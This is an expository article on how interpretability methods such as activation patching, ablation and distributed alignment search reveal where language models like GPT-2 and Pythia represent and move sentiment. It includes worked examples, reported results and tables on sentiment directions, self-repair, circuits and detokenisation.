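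Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together. When Zhang and Nanda did this for MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A peak in a plot of such results reflects the combined effect of all the patched layers and can't be attributed to the middle layer alone.

Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many texts, so it needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the component does. If ablating an MLP block ruins sentiment classification, the block may handle sentiment, or the model may need it to process English at all. Activation patching replaces the output with the one from a matched prompt, which leaves most of the component's other functions intact.

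Finally, a researcher can patch along a single direction. With $h$ as the vector at the chosen place and $\hat{u}$ as a unit vector, the patched value is

$$h' = h^{\text{corr}} + \left[(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corr}}) \cdot \hat{u}\right]\hat{u}.$$

Patching along a direction $\hat{u}$ transfers the clean run's component along $\hat{u}$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The direction can come from a probe, but a probe is trained only to separate positive from negative texts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from its effect on the model's output. Gradient descent adjusts $\hat{u}$ while the model's weights stay fixed.

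Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a sentiment direction $\hat{u}$ using pairs of positive and negative reviews. They patched the component of each review's activations along $\hat{u}$ into the model's run on the other review, and adjusted $\hat{u}$ to push the output as far as possible towards the answer for the review that supplied the patch.

DAS can also learn a subspace of several dimensions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. The method rotates the vector into new coordinates, replaces some of them and rotates the result back. In the original version, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, which learns that number too.

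### Stream patching in a 12-layer example

Patching the residual stream can mislead. For example, a hypothetical 12-layer model is run on the two film reviews above, which differ only in "great" and "terrible". The logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run.

The model's residual stream has a value of +3 along the sentiment direction at "great" and −3 at "terrible". The embedding supplies a third of each value, and the MLP block in layer 1 adds the rest. One attention head in layer 6 then copies a sixth of the value to the final colon, one in layer 7 copies half, and one in layer 8 copies a third. Nothing else affects the answer, so the logit difference is the sum of what these three heads write.

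The table gives the logit difference after each patch, with the normalised effect in brackets.

| Stream replaced after | At the changed word | At the final position | At all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 5 | +3 (1.00) | −3 (0.00) | +3 (1.00) |
| Layer 6 | +2 (0.83) | −2 (0.17) | +3 (1.00) |
| Layer 7 | −1 (0.33) | +1 (0.67) | +3 (1.00) |
| Layer 8 to layer 12 | −3 (0.00) | +3 (1.00) | +3 (1.00) |

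If we patch the activation at the changed word after layer 6, the head in layer 6 has already written −0.5 to the final position. The heads in layers 7 and 8 then read the clean value and write +1.5 and +1, bringing the total to +2.

The values at the two ends do not depend on these invented details. At the embedding, the two runs differ only at the changed word, so replacing that one vector makes the whole run identical to the clean one. The final colon has the same embedding in both runs, so replacing it has no effect. After layer 12, the model computes its answer from the final position alone, so replacing the residual stream at that position restores the clean answer, and replacing it at the changed word has no effect. Even a model with random weights would give these results, as long as its logit differences for the two prompts were not equal.

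Replacing the residual stream at all positions fully restores the original output, whichever layer is patched, because the remaining layers have no other input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) similarly describes the residual stream at the last token as a full bottleneck for the computation at that position. This does not hold in models with Attention Residuals, where later layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly.

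All the heads that move sentiment in this model are in layers 6 to 8, but the patching results can make sentiment appear to sit elsewhere. It appears near the input if we plot only the changed word, and near the output if we plot only the final position. The highest effect at each layer is 1 up to layer 5, 0.83 at layer 6, 0.67 at layer 7, and 1 again from layer 8. This pattern resembles the strong form of the boundary claim, in which sentiment sits at both ends with little in between.

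The informative layers are those where the effect passes from one position to another. Wu, Geiger and colleagues measured such a transfer in GPT-2 small in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the name-choosing task and patched it at the last token. In the ninth of the 12 layers, the patch produced the intended answer in about 11% of cases at the layer's input, 48% at the output of its attention block and 69% at the layer's output. The attention block in that layer therefore brings much of the information to the last token.

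A transfer shows where information moves, which may not be where the model computes it. In the 12-layer example, the MLP block in layer 1 supplies two thirds of the sentiment signal, but the effect at the changed word is 1 both before and after that layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly says that activation patching finds where information becomes causally effective during a run, but that locating its source in the weights takes other evidence.

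Real models can also pass the information through a third position, such as the full stop after the review. Patching would then have an effect at the changed word in early layers and at the final position in late layers, but a plot of those two positions would show almost no effect in the layers between. Published experiments on sentiment have found such intermediate positions, so a patching sweep has to cover every position.

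### Patching one component's output

Patching the output of a single component has no guaranteed effect at the first or last layer. In the 12-layer example, patching the MLP block in layer 1 at the changed word moves the reading there from −3 to +1, because the embedding still contributes −1. The logit difference becomes +1, an effect of 0.67. The three heads have effects of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33 at the final position, and every component in layers 9 to 12 has an effect of 0. These effects add up to more than 1 because the MLP block acts through the heads.

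A large effect from patching a component in the first or last layer is therefore evidence about the model, unlike the same result for the residual stream. But it may not be evidence about sentiment. Zhang and Nanda found large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL and discounted them because the first MLP block in GPT-2 models strongly influences the output whatever the task. Showing that GPT-2 processes sentiment in its first layer requires a comparison with an unrelated task.

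A component near the output can score highly for work done by earlier components, because its saved output already reflects their clean values. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer, but restoring only the head's output does not, even though the circuit needs both. Similarly, a late head could score highly even if it only turned a finished sentiment judgement into the word "Positive".

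### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in a model recalling facts, another layer made up for part of the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the study as showing about 70% compensation. The remaining 30% is usually enough to detect the original component.

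Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They first measured a head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without going through any later component. Then they replaced the output with one from an unrelated text and measured how much the logit really changed:

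$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Across a million tokens in Pythia-1B, many heads showed partial self-repair on average, meaning that the model partly compensated when they were removed. Other models and sizes showed the same effect. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, from almost none to so much that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

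Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow. For a head with no other components after it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

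Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. Setting the head's output to zero can distort the scale more than replacing it with the head's output on another text. Rushing and Nanda examined one head where setting the output to zero sometimes raised the logit.

Self-repair could bias claims about depth. Many later components can compensate for ablating a head in the middle of the network, but in Pythia only layer normalisation can compensate for ablating a head in the last layer. Ablation may therefore make the later of two heads look more important even if they contribute equally.

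Layers also counteract each other without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to add a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network and more frequent at punctuation and numbers than at ordinary words. Intervention experiments confirmed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

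In these models, the next layer may therefore partly cancel a patch to one layer's output. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so component patching could give different results in GPT-2 and Llama even if both processed sentiment at the same relative depth.

### Directions that act through dormant pathways

Patching along a learned direction can change a model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and illustrate it with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum weighted by $(0, 2, 1)$. The output therefore equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0.

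For a corrupted input of −3 and a clean input of +3, the hidden values are $(-3, 0, -3)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units, changes the corrupted hidden values to $(0, 3, -3)$, so the output is $2 \times 3 - 3 = 3$. The patch fully restores the clean answer even though the third unit still holds the corrupted value, because the difference in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second unit.

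Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name-choosing task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names in the 3,072 neurons of an MLP block that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that space have no effect on the block's output. Patching along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

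The effect of a direction learned in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% before the equivalent removal to 127.5% after it. On this scale, 100% means the preference disappears. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues use 100% for a complete reversal, so percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. They found one even after replacing a block's weights with random numbers. A search for sentiment among MLP neurons could therefore succeed in many layers, including layers that contribute nothing.

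In their reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks distribute information. They also argue that the removal test rejects good explanations. When they applied the test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which does carry the signal, only 20% of the effect remained.

That calculation keeps the remaining vector at its reduced length, but the patching formula assumes a unit vector. When the vector is rescaled to unit length, the patch fully restores the output, but so does the equivalent patch for the supposedly illusory direction. A network with a single output number therefore can't show whether the test works.

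Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They note that the 46.7% reduction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, and conclude that the method failed to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this shift is large for one component, since three shifts of that size would be enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training each direction on a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need not work for any other fact. This second objection does not apply to the name-choosing result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentences.

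The two groups agree that patching the learned direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with about 4% for the MLP block. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted their sentiment directions in the residual stream, so the dispute has little bearing on their work.

A direction in the residual stream can still overfit if it is trained on too few examples. With only one pair of prompts, the direction from the corrupted vector to the clean one fits perfectly. Patching along it reproduces the clean vector exactly, so at the changed word's embedding it would restore the full +3 in any model. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by testing their directions on adjectives left out of the training set.

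## How a model carries sentiment from a word to its answer

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* gives the most complete account of how sentiment gets from a word to the model's answer. Tigges and colleagues fitted sentiment directions, ablated them and traced circuits in open models of up to 7 billion parameters. The figures below come from the published version of 2024. An early version appeared in 2023 as *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues). Two circuit studies from 2026 looked at other prompts and tasks.

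These studies count layers and heads from 0. GPT-2 small therefore has layers 0 to 11, and "head 7.5" means head 5 in layer 7.

### Fitting the direction

The simplest prompts were short film reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each review used one of 85 adjectives and one of 8 verbs, either both positive or both negative. A model that has detected the sentiment should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". Because many continuations would fit, the researchers averaged the logit difference over a set of positive words and a set of negative ones.

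At each layer, three methods each fitted a direction to the residual stream at the adjective. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without labels, and its direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. The second direction is the weight vector of a linear probe fitted by logistic regression, and the third comes from distributed alignment search (DAS).

Cosine similarity measures how closely the three results agree. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space this large. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, the similarities were between 0.82 and 0.95, while a random direction scored no more than 0.02 with any of the three. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all three methods approximate the same direction. The similarities were lower in some other models, between 0.46 and 0.55 in Gemma-2B and only 0.30 between the k-means and DAS directions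 in StableLM-3B. These values are far above chance but are weak evidence for a single direction in those models.

It is partly a matter of description whether a model has one direction with two ends or separate directions for positive and negative. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. If $x$ is that direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, then

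$$p = x + y, \qquad n = x - y$$

point towards positive and negative sentiment, and $x$ and $y$ can be recovered from $p$ and $n$ just as easily. Keeman's probes for emotional as against neutral text may have relied on something like $x$.

### From toy reviews to real ones

To test whether models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched it in Pythia-1.4B, one layer at a time, in toy reviews with unseen adjectives and in real reviews. For the real reviews, they took phrases from the test portion of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and dropped the 17% that the model misclassified. They then made 460 pairs, each with a positive and a negative phrase of the same length in tokens.

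The table gives the best result across layers for each direction. A change of 100% means the logit difference has reversed its sign and kept its size.

| Direction | Toy reviews: change in logit difference | Toy reviews: answers flipped | Treebank: change in logit difference | Treebank: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
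| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a template and a few dozen adjectives flipped more than half of the model's answers on real reviews. The true figure may be a little lower, because the researchers reported the result from the layer that did best on these pairs. The probe's direction flipped only 16.8% of the answers, so a direction that separates positive from negative words well can leave out much of what the model uses.

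DAS can also fit two or three dimensions. This hardly changed the logit difference on toy reviews, but it flipped a smaller share of Treebank answers, 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. The extra dimensions probably captured quirks of the toy reviews' template, which supports the view that a single dimension carries what the two tasks have in common.

In six models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2B, the sentiment direction transferred best to the Treebank near the middle of the network. This result reflects how the models work rather than the patching method, because patching one direction at the embedding, unlike patching the whole residual stream there, isn't guaranteed to have an effect.

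Results from GPT-2 small suggest why the middle layers do better. Tigges and colleagues fitted k-means clusters to adjectives and used them to classify the sentiment of other words. At the embedding, the clusters classified all the unseen adjectives and 83% of the verbs correctly, but did no better than chance on adverbs in sentences about a traveller. At layer 6, they classified 84% of the adverbs correctly. The early layers may therefore represent sentiment differently for different parts of speech, and later layers may bring these representations into a common form. However, the percentages imply a test set of only 38 adverbs, and accuracy fell from 79% at layer 4 to 58% at layer 5 before rising again at layer 6.

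Similarly, in the Pythia models, the sentiment direction fitted to English adjectives gave sensible readings for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, but only after the first couple of layers. The tokeniser splits many French words into fragments, which the model probably has to combine before it can represent the word's meaning.

### Negation reverses the sign

After the first layer, the reading along the sentiment direction mostly reflects the word itself. From a large sample of web text, Tigges and colleagues took the 0.1% of tokens with the highest readings in GPT-2 small and the 0.1% with the lowest. For the best direction, GPT-4's labels agreed with the sign of the reading in just over 90% of cases. Most other tokens were neutral.

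The layers after that take account of context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the words "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and become positive within a few layers, while "like" goes from positive to negative. The researchers compared the reading at the negated word after layer 1 and after layer 10 in 27 such examples. The sign reversed in 96% of the examples with the k-means and DAS directions and in all of them with the logistic regression direction. The median size of the reversed reading was between 69% and 107% of the original, depending on the direction.

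The evidence for the reversal is correlational, since the researchers did not patch the components that produce it. They did find some likely candidates by looking for MLP neurons whose output points along the sentiment direction. One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, one in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and one in layer 6 responds to "but" after "not bad".

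The researchers traced the "hesitate" neuron back through the network by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Much of the difference came from head 1.0, which attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". The MLP block in layer 2 and two heads in layer 3 also contributed. At least some negation therefore begins by layer 3, well before the late layers that Hatua emphasised, but a handful of neurons is too small a sample to establish how much of it happens early.

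### Storage at commas and full stops

Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads at the end of the prompt read the sentiment of a review directly from its adjectives and verbs. They also found that models collect the sentiment of a phrase at a later token that has no sentiment of its own, such as a comma, a full stop or a repeated noun, and that later heads read it from there. The researchers call this the summarization motif.

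One test of how a model carries sentiment uses short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "Jack feels very". The test measures how much more likely the model makes "excited" than "nervous" as the next word. Swapping "loves" and "hates" reverses the right answer.

The researchers replaced the value vectors, which attention heads copy from each position, with those from the swapped story, either at the words before each comma or at the commas and full stops. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend less to the altered positions. When they patched the words, they also held the punctuation at its original values so that the change could not reach the answer through the commas.

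In Pythia-2.8B, patching the words lowered the logit difference by 38%, and patching the punctuation lowered it by 37%. Patching everything lowered it by 75%, the sum of the two. The punctuation therefore mattered about as much as the words, even though the commas and full stops are the same in both stories.

The experiment gave similar results in six other models:

| Model | Words before the commas | Commas and full stops | All positions |
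|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −38% | −37% | −75% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −46% | −68% | −152% |
| Mistral-7B | −16% | −100% | −155% |
| Gemma-2B | −68% | −42% | −152% |
| Gemma-7B | −42% | −52% | −120% |
| Qwen-1.8B | −71% | −72% | −181% |
| Qwen-7B | −32% | −36% | −145% |

Punctuation has a large effect in every model, but the size of that effect ranges from about 0.6 times that of the words in Gemma-2B to about 6 times in Mistral-7B. In every model except Pythia-2.8B, the two separate effects add up to less than the total, and in Qwen-7B they add up to less than half of it. Part of the answer in these models must depend on the words and punctuation together, or on positions in neither group.

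Distance also changes how much the full stops affect the answer relative to the words before them. The researchers tested this in Pythia-2.8B with a shorter version of the story, in which each preference ended in a full stop. They inserted irrelevant sentences after the preferences, about hats and bicycle rides for instance, then patched the full stops and the preceding words separately and compared how much each changed the answer.

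| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops divided by effect of words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The full stops had less than a third of the effect of the words when there was no extra text, but 15% more effect than the words when there were 22 extra tokens. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summary positions may matter more as models handle longer texts. That is plausible, but 22 tokens is about one sentence, so these results are weak evidence about whole documents.

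The researchers looked for the same behaviour in real reviews, using Treebank sentences that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers then replaced the component along the DAS direction with its average value.

| What the researchers ablated | Change in logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
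| Sentiment direction, all tokens | −71% | 62% |
| Random directions, all tokens | less than 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Whole residual stream, commas only | −17% | 81% |

Removing one direction from every token in every layer destroyed most of the model's ability to do the task. Tigges and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports this loss as 76% of the 50 percentage points of accuracy above chance, compared with 36% when the direction was removed only at commas. On longer IMDB reviews, removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

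The commas account for 18 of the 38 points of lost accuracy, or nearly half, but only about a quarter of the drop in logit difference. The two measures differ because accuracy changes only when an answer flips between positive and negative. Replacing the whole vector at the commas did no more damage than replacing only the sentiment direction, so the commas seem to contribute little to this task apart from sentiment. The researchers did not compare commas with other neutral words, such as "the", so the experiment cannot show that commas are special in real reviews.

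Summary positions may also help explain why the last token was not consistently the most informative for the probes of Di Palma and colleagues. If the model stores the sentiment of each phrase at the end of that phrase, a probe that reads only the last token of the review will miss some of it.

### The heads that move sentiment

Tigges and colleagues used path patching on the toy reviews in GPT-2 small to find the heads responsible. They first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, then looked for earlier heads that affected those. This gave a circuit of nine heads.

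Heads 7.1 and 7.5, and the weaker head 6.4, attend from the second "movie" in the prompt back to the adjective and the verb, and write the sentiment of those two words at "movie". At the end of the prompt, heads 8.5 and 9.10 read mainly from "movie", heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read directly from the adjective and the verb, and head 9.2 does both. The summary here is at a noun, so the motif does not depend on punctuation.

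All nine heads are in the second half of the network. Patching the circuit at the adjective and the verb flipped 97% of the model's answers, while patching only the sentiment direction at those positions flipped 58.3%. The direction therefore accounts for most of what these heads pass on, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

The toy stories need more steps, and Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model tested that could complete them. In this model, heads in layer 12 and later copy sentiment from the relevant comma to the repeated name and to "feels". Heads in layers up to 22 then read it at the final token. Heads 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10 take part in both steps, which is possible because a later head can read what an earlier one has written.

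The model has 32 layers, so these heads lie at relative depths of about 0.38 to 0.69, compared with 0.5 to 0.92 in GPT-2 small. The difference could come from the task as easily as from the size of the model. The Pythia circuit is incomplete, because the researchers did not work out in detail how sentiment reaches the comma.

They also looked almost only at attention heads, and say they probably missed some circuitry. The negation neurons suggest that some of the missing circuitry is in the MLP blocks. Self-repair may also have made the heads look less important than they are.

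### The same circuit at different strengths

Researchers chose the toy prompts because models handle them well, but in practice, accuracy can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. In *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a badly worded prompt prevents the model from representing sentiment or only from using it. They conclude that the model encodes sentiment consistently, but that some prompts activate the circuit for the task only weakly.

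They worked with sparse autoencoders, which decompose an internal vector $h$ as follows:

$$h = b + Dz + e.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ lists how active each feature is, with most entries zero, and $e$ is the remaining error. The circuit consists of features and the connections between them. Raising the entries of $z$ for those features strengthens the circuit by moving $h$ further along their directions.

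*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail the experiment by Li and colleagues, who studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma, they used features from the residual stream, the MLP blocks and the attention blocks, with about 16,000 features in each dictionary. They derived the circuit from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and used separate labelled examples to choose the amplification strength. The scores below are Gemma's F1 on SST-2, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

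| Prompt template | Original model | Circuit amplified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 45.29 | 82.48 | 37.19 |
| T2 | 68.53 | 83.52 | 14.99 |
| T3 | 80.33 | 86.61 | 6.28 |
| T4 | 86.43 | 89.39 | 2.96 |

Amplifying features narrowed the gap between the best and worst prompts from 41 points to 7. Amplification can't add information that the vectors lack, so the model must have had usable information about sentiment even with the worst prompt.

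It is less certain that weak activation caused the poor scores. The worst prompts also had the most room to improve, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the results do not distinguish this from the proposed cause. A prompt can also fail in other ways, such as by making one answer more likely regardless of the review, and a stronger sentiment signal could overcome that too. Li and colleagues write only that prompt sensitivity "may stem from task activation failure".

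### Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment

*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) studies a task in which the answer should have the opposite sentiment to the text, rather than the same sentiment as in classification. A typical prompt is "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", and the model succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to "bad" than to "good". The paper tests GPT-2 (12 layers), Pythia-410M (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) on 200 word pairs with each of three kinds of prompt, from bare labels to full instructions.

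One study used the logit lens to see how the preference for "bad" builds up over the layers. It traced the circuit with transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks that imitate an MLP block and split its computation into separate features. In GPT-2, successful and failed cases began to diverge around layer 6, and from there two mechanisms competed.

One mechanism preserves the original sentiment through heads 10.1 and 10.4, which attend from the final token to "good" and raise the score for "good". The other changes the sentiment. Head 7.5 brings information from the label "Negative" to the final token, where the MLP blocks in layers 8 and 9 use it to favour "bad". Heads 9.7 and 10.7 contribute information about the original word, which the model needs to find a suitable opposite.

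A second version of the task supports this account. If the prompt ends with "This movie is not", the right continuation is "good". Heads 10.1 and 10.4 still repeat the original word, but this now helps the model.

The other two models show a similar competition at different depths. In Pythia-410M, heads 13.10 and 15.7 carry the label and head 17.9 preserves the original word. In Llama-3.2-1B, the main heads of the two mechanisms lie between layers 5 and 14. MLP blocks contribute less to the transformation there than in GPT-2, and attention heads contribute more.

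Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the vector that head 7.5 copies from the label by factors of up to 1,024. On SST-2 sentences, the share of GPT-2's rewrites that reversed the sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, while the number of edited tokens changed by less than 10%. Amplifying head 13.10 in Pythia had a similar effect. Factors this large produce values that the model would never reach by itself, so the experiment is better evidence that amplifying the head can steer the model's answer than of how much the head normally contributes.

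### One circuit or several

Nguyen and colleagues highlight five of GPT-2's 144 heads, and three of those (7.5, 10.1 and 10.4) also belong to the nine-head circuit for completing reviews. Five heads chosen at random would share about 0.3 heads with that circuit on average. The overlap is somewhat less surprising than this comparison suggests, because some late heads probably matter for any task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

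The heads also do similar work in both tasks. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 read a sentiment word and push the answer towards the same sentiment, which helps the model complete a review but works against it when the task is to reverse one. Head 7.5 takes sentiment from the adjective and the verb in one task and from the label "Negative" in the other. It may be a general-purpose head that reads whichever earlier word matters for the sentiment of what comes next.

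Other components differ between the tasks. The heads that read summaries from "movie" are not prominent in rewriting, and the MLP blocks in layers 8 and 9 have no counterpart in the nine-head circuit. This is partly because Tigges and colleagues concentrated on heads. Yet they also found separate routes within a single task. In Pythia-2.8B, some heads responded mainly to changes in the words of a phrase and others mainly to changes at the comma, while one responded strongly to both.

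Li and colleagues found that strengthening the same features helped with every prompt. This shows that the circuit can produce the right answer when amplified, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. With their best prompt, the model scored 86.43 without this strengthening, and it could have relied partly on other routes.

The evidence fits best with several overlapping circuits in which components in different layers write to a shared sentiment direction, and the model reads it at different places depending on the prompt. The evidence for this shared direction is strong in the tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied. Its role in rewriting is still an assumption, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the heads they studied act through it. One could test this by patching only the sentiment direction at "good" and at "Negative" and checking whether the effects of heads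 7.5, 10.1 and 10.4 change as predicted.

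## Whether sentiment processing sits at the input and output ends

One can argue for the boundary claim from three general facts about transformers:

1. The embedding already separates positive words from negative ones.
2. The first layers assemble tokens into words.
3. The last layers turn concepts into scores for the next token.

If a model judges sentiment by recognising words and then naming the answer, most of the processing should happen near its input and output. This conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that the sentiment needs little processing in between. Experiments support the first three premises fairly well, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth.

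### Polarity in the embedding

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found that a model's embedding table holds a great deal of information about concepts. Their method uses only the sign of each number in a vector. They took 175 concepts, such as animals, professions and emotions, and chose up to 50 tokens for each. For dimension $d$, let $p_d^+$ be the share of the concept's tokens with a positive value, and $p_d^-$ the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is

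$$\text{Score}_d = \frac{1 + |p_d^+ - p_d^-|}{2}.$$

If a dimension is positive for 90% of emotion words and 40% of other tokens, it scores 0.75, the threshold for counting it as part of the concept. A token matches the concept more closely when more of those dimensions have the expected sign.

This match separated the concepts' tokens from the rest in the embedding, before any layer had run, with an average AUROC of 0.995 to 1.000 in four models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The same tokens seem to have been used both to define and to test each concept, which would inflate the scores. But in Gemma 3-4B, tokens held out of the first step still scored 0.990 at layer 26.

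A feature for "emotion" separates emotion words from other words, but this does not show that positive words differ from negative ones. The clusters that Tigges and colleagues fitted at GPT-2 small's embedding separated positive from negative adjectives and most positive from negative verbs, but did not do so for adverbs. The first premise is therefore sound for common sentiment adjectives and weaker for other words.

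If the embedding of "great" already supplies the word's polarity, the first layers do not have to compute it. Polarity in the embeddings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that models process sentiment at the input and output ends. It shows that some sentiment information starts at the input end, but not that the model processes sentiment there.

### Assembling words from tokens

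Detokenisation is the step in which a model combines the fragments of a split word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of it in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, found without running the model on any text.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector $r_i$ to each token's embedding $e_i$. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ in the first layer therefore splits into six terms:

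$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + r_i W r_j^\top + r_i W e_j^\top + e_i W r_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,r_j^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

$W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma$ is the scaling factor from layer normalisation. The first term measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. For the fragment "iens", two heads gave the highest value to "sap", which completes "sapiens". For "Jackson", one head gave high values to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The terms that depend only on position are larger for nearby tokens. Together, these terms direct attention to nearby related tokens, as detokenisation requires.

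Weights show what a head tends to attend to, but not how much the rest of the model depends on it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this dependence with activation patching. They artificially split words that the tokeniser keeps whole, then compared the vector at the last fragment with the vector for the whole word, near the end of the network. In Llama 2-7B, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

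Because the two words share their last fragment, any difference between them must come from the first. Busigin and Pinter patched the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) from the successful word into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component did. For pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", the same patch closed 1%, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. The attention block thus brings in the earlier fragment, and the MLP block combines it with the current one.

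The same two steps appeared in twelve models. Models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, completed them in fewer layers than models with learned position vectors.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in the model | First layer to close 80% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 |
| Llama 2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 |
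| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi (a distance penalty) | 30 | 5 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 |
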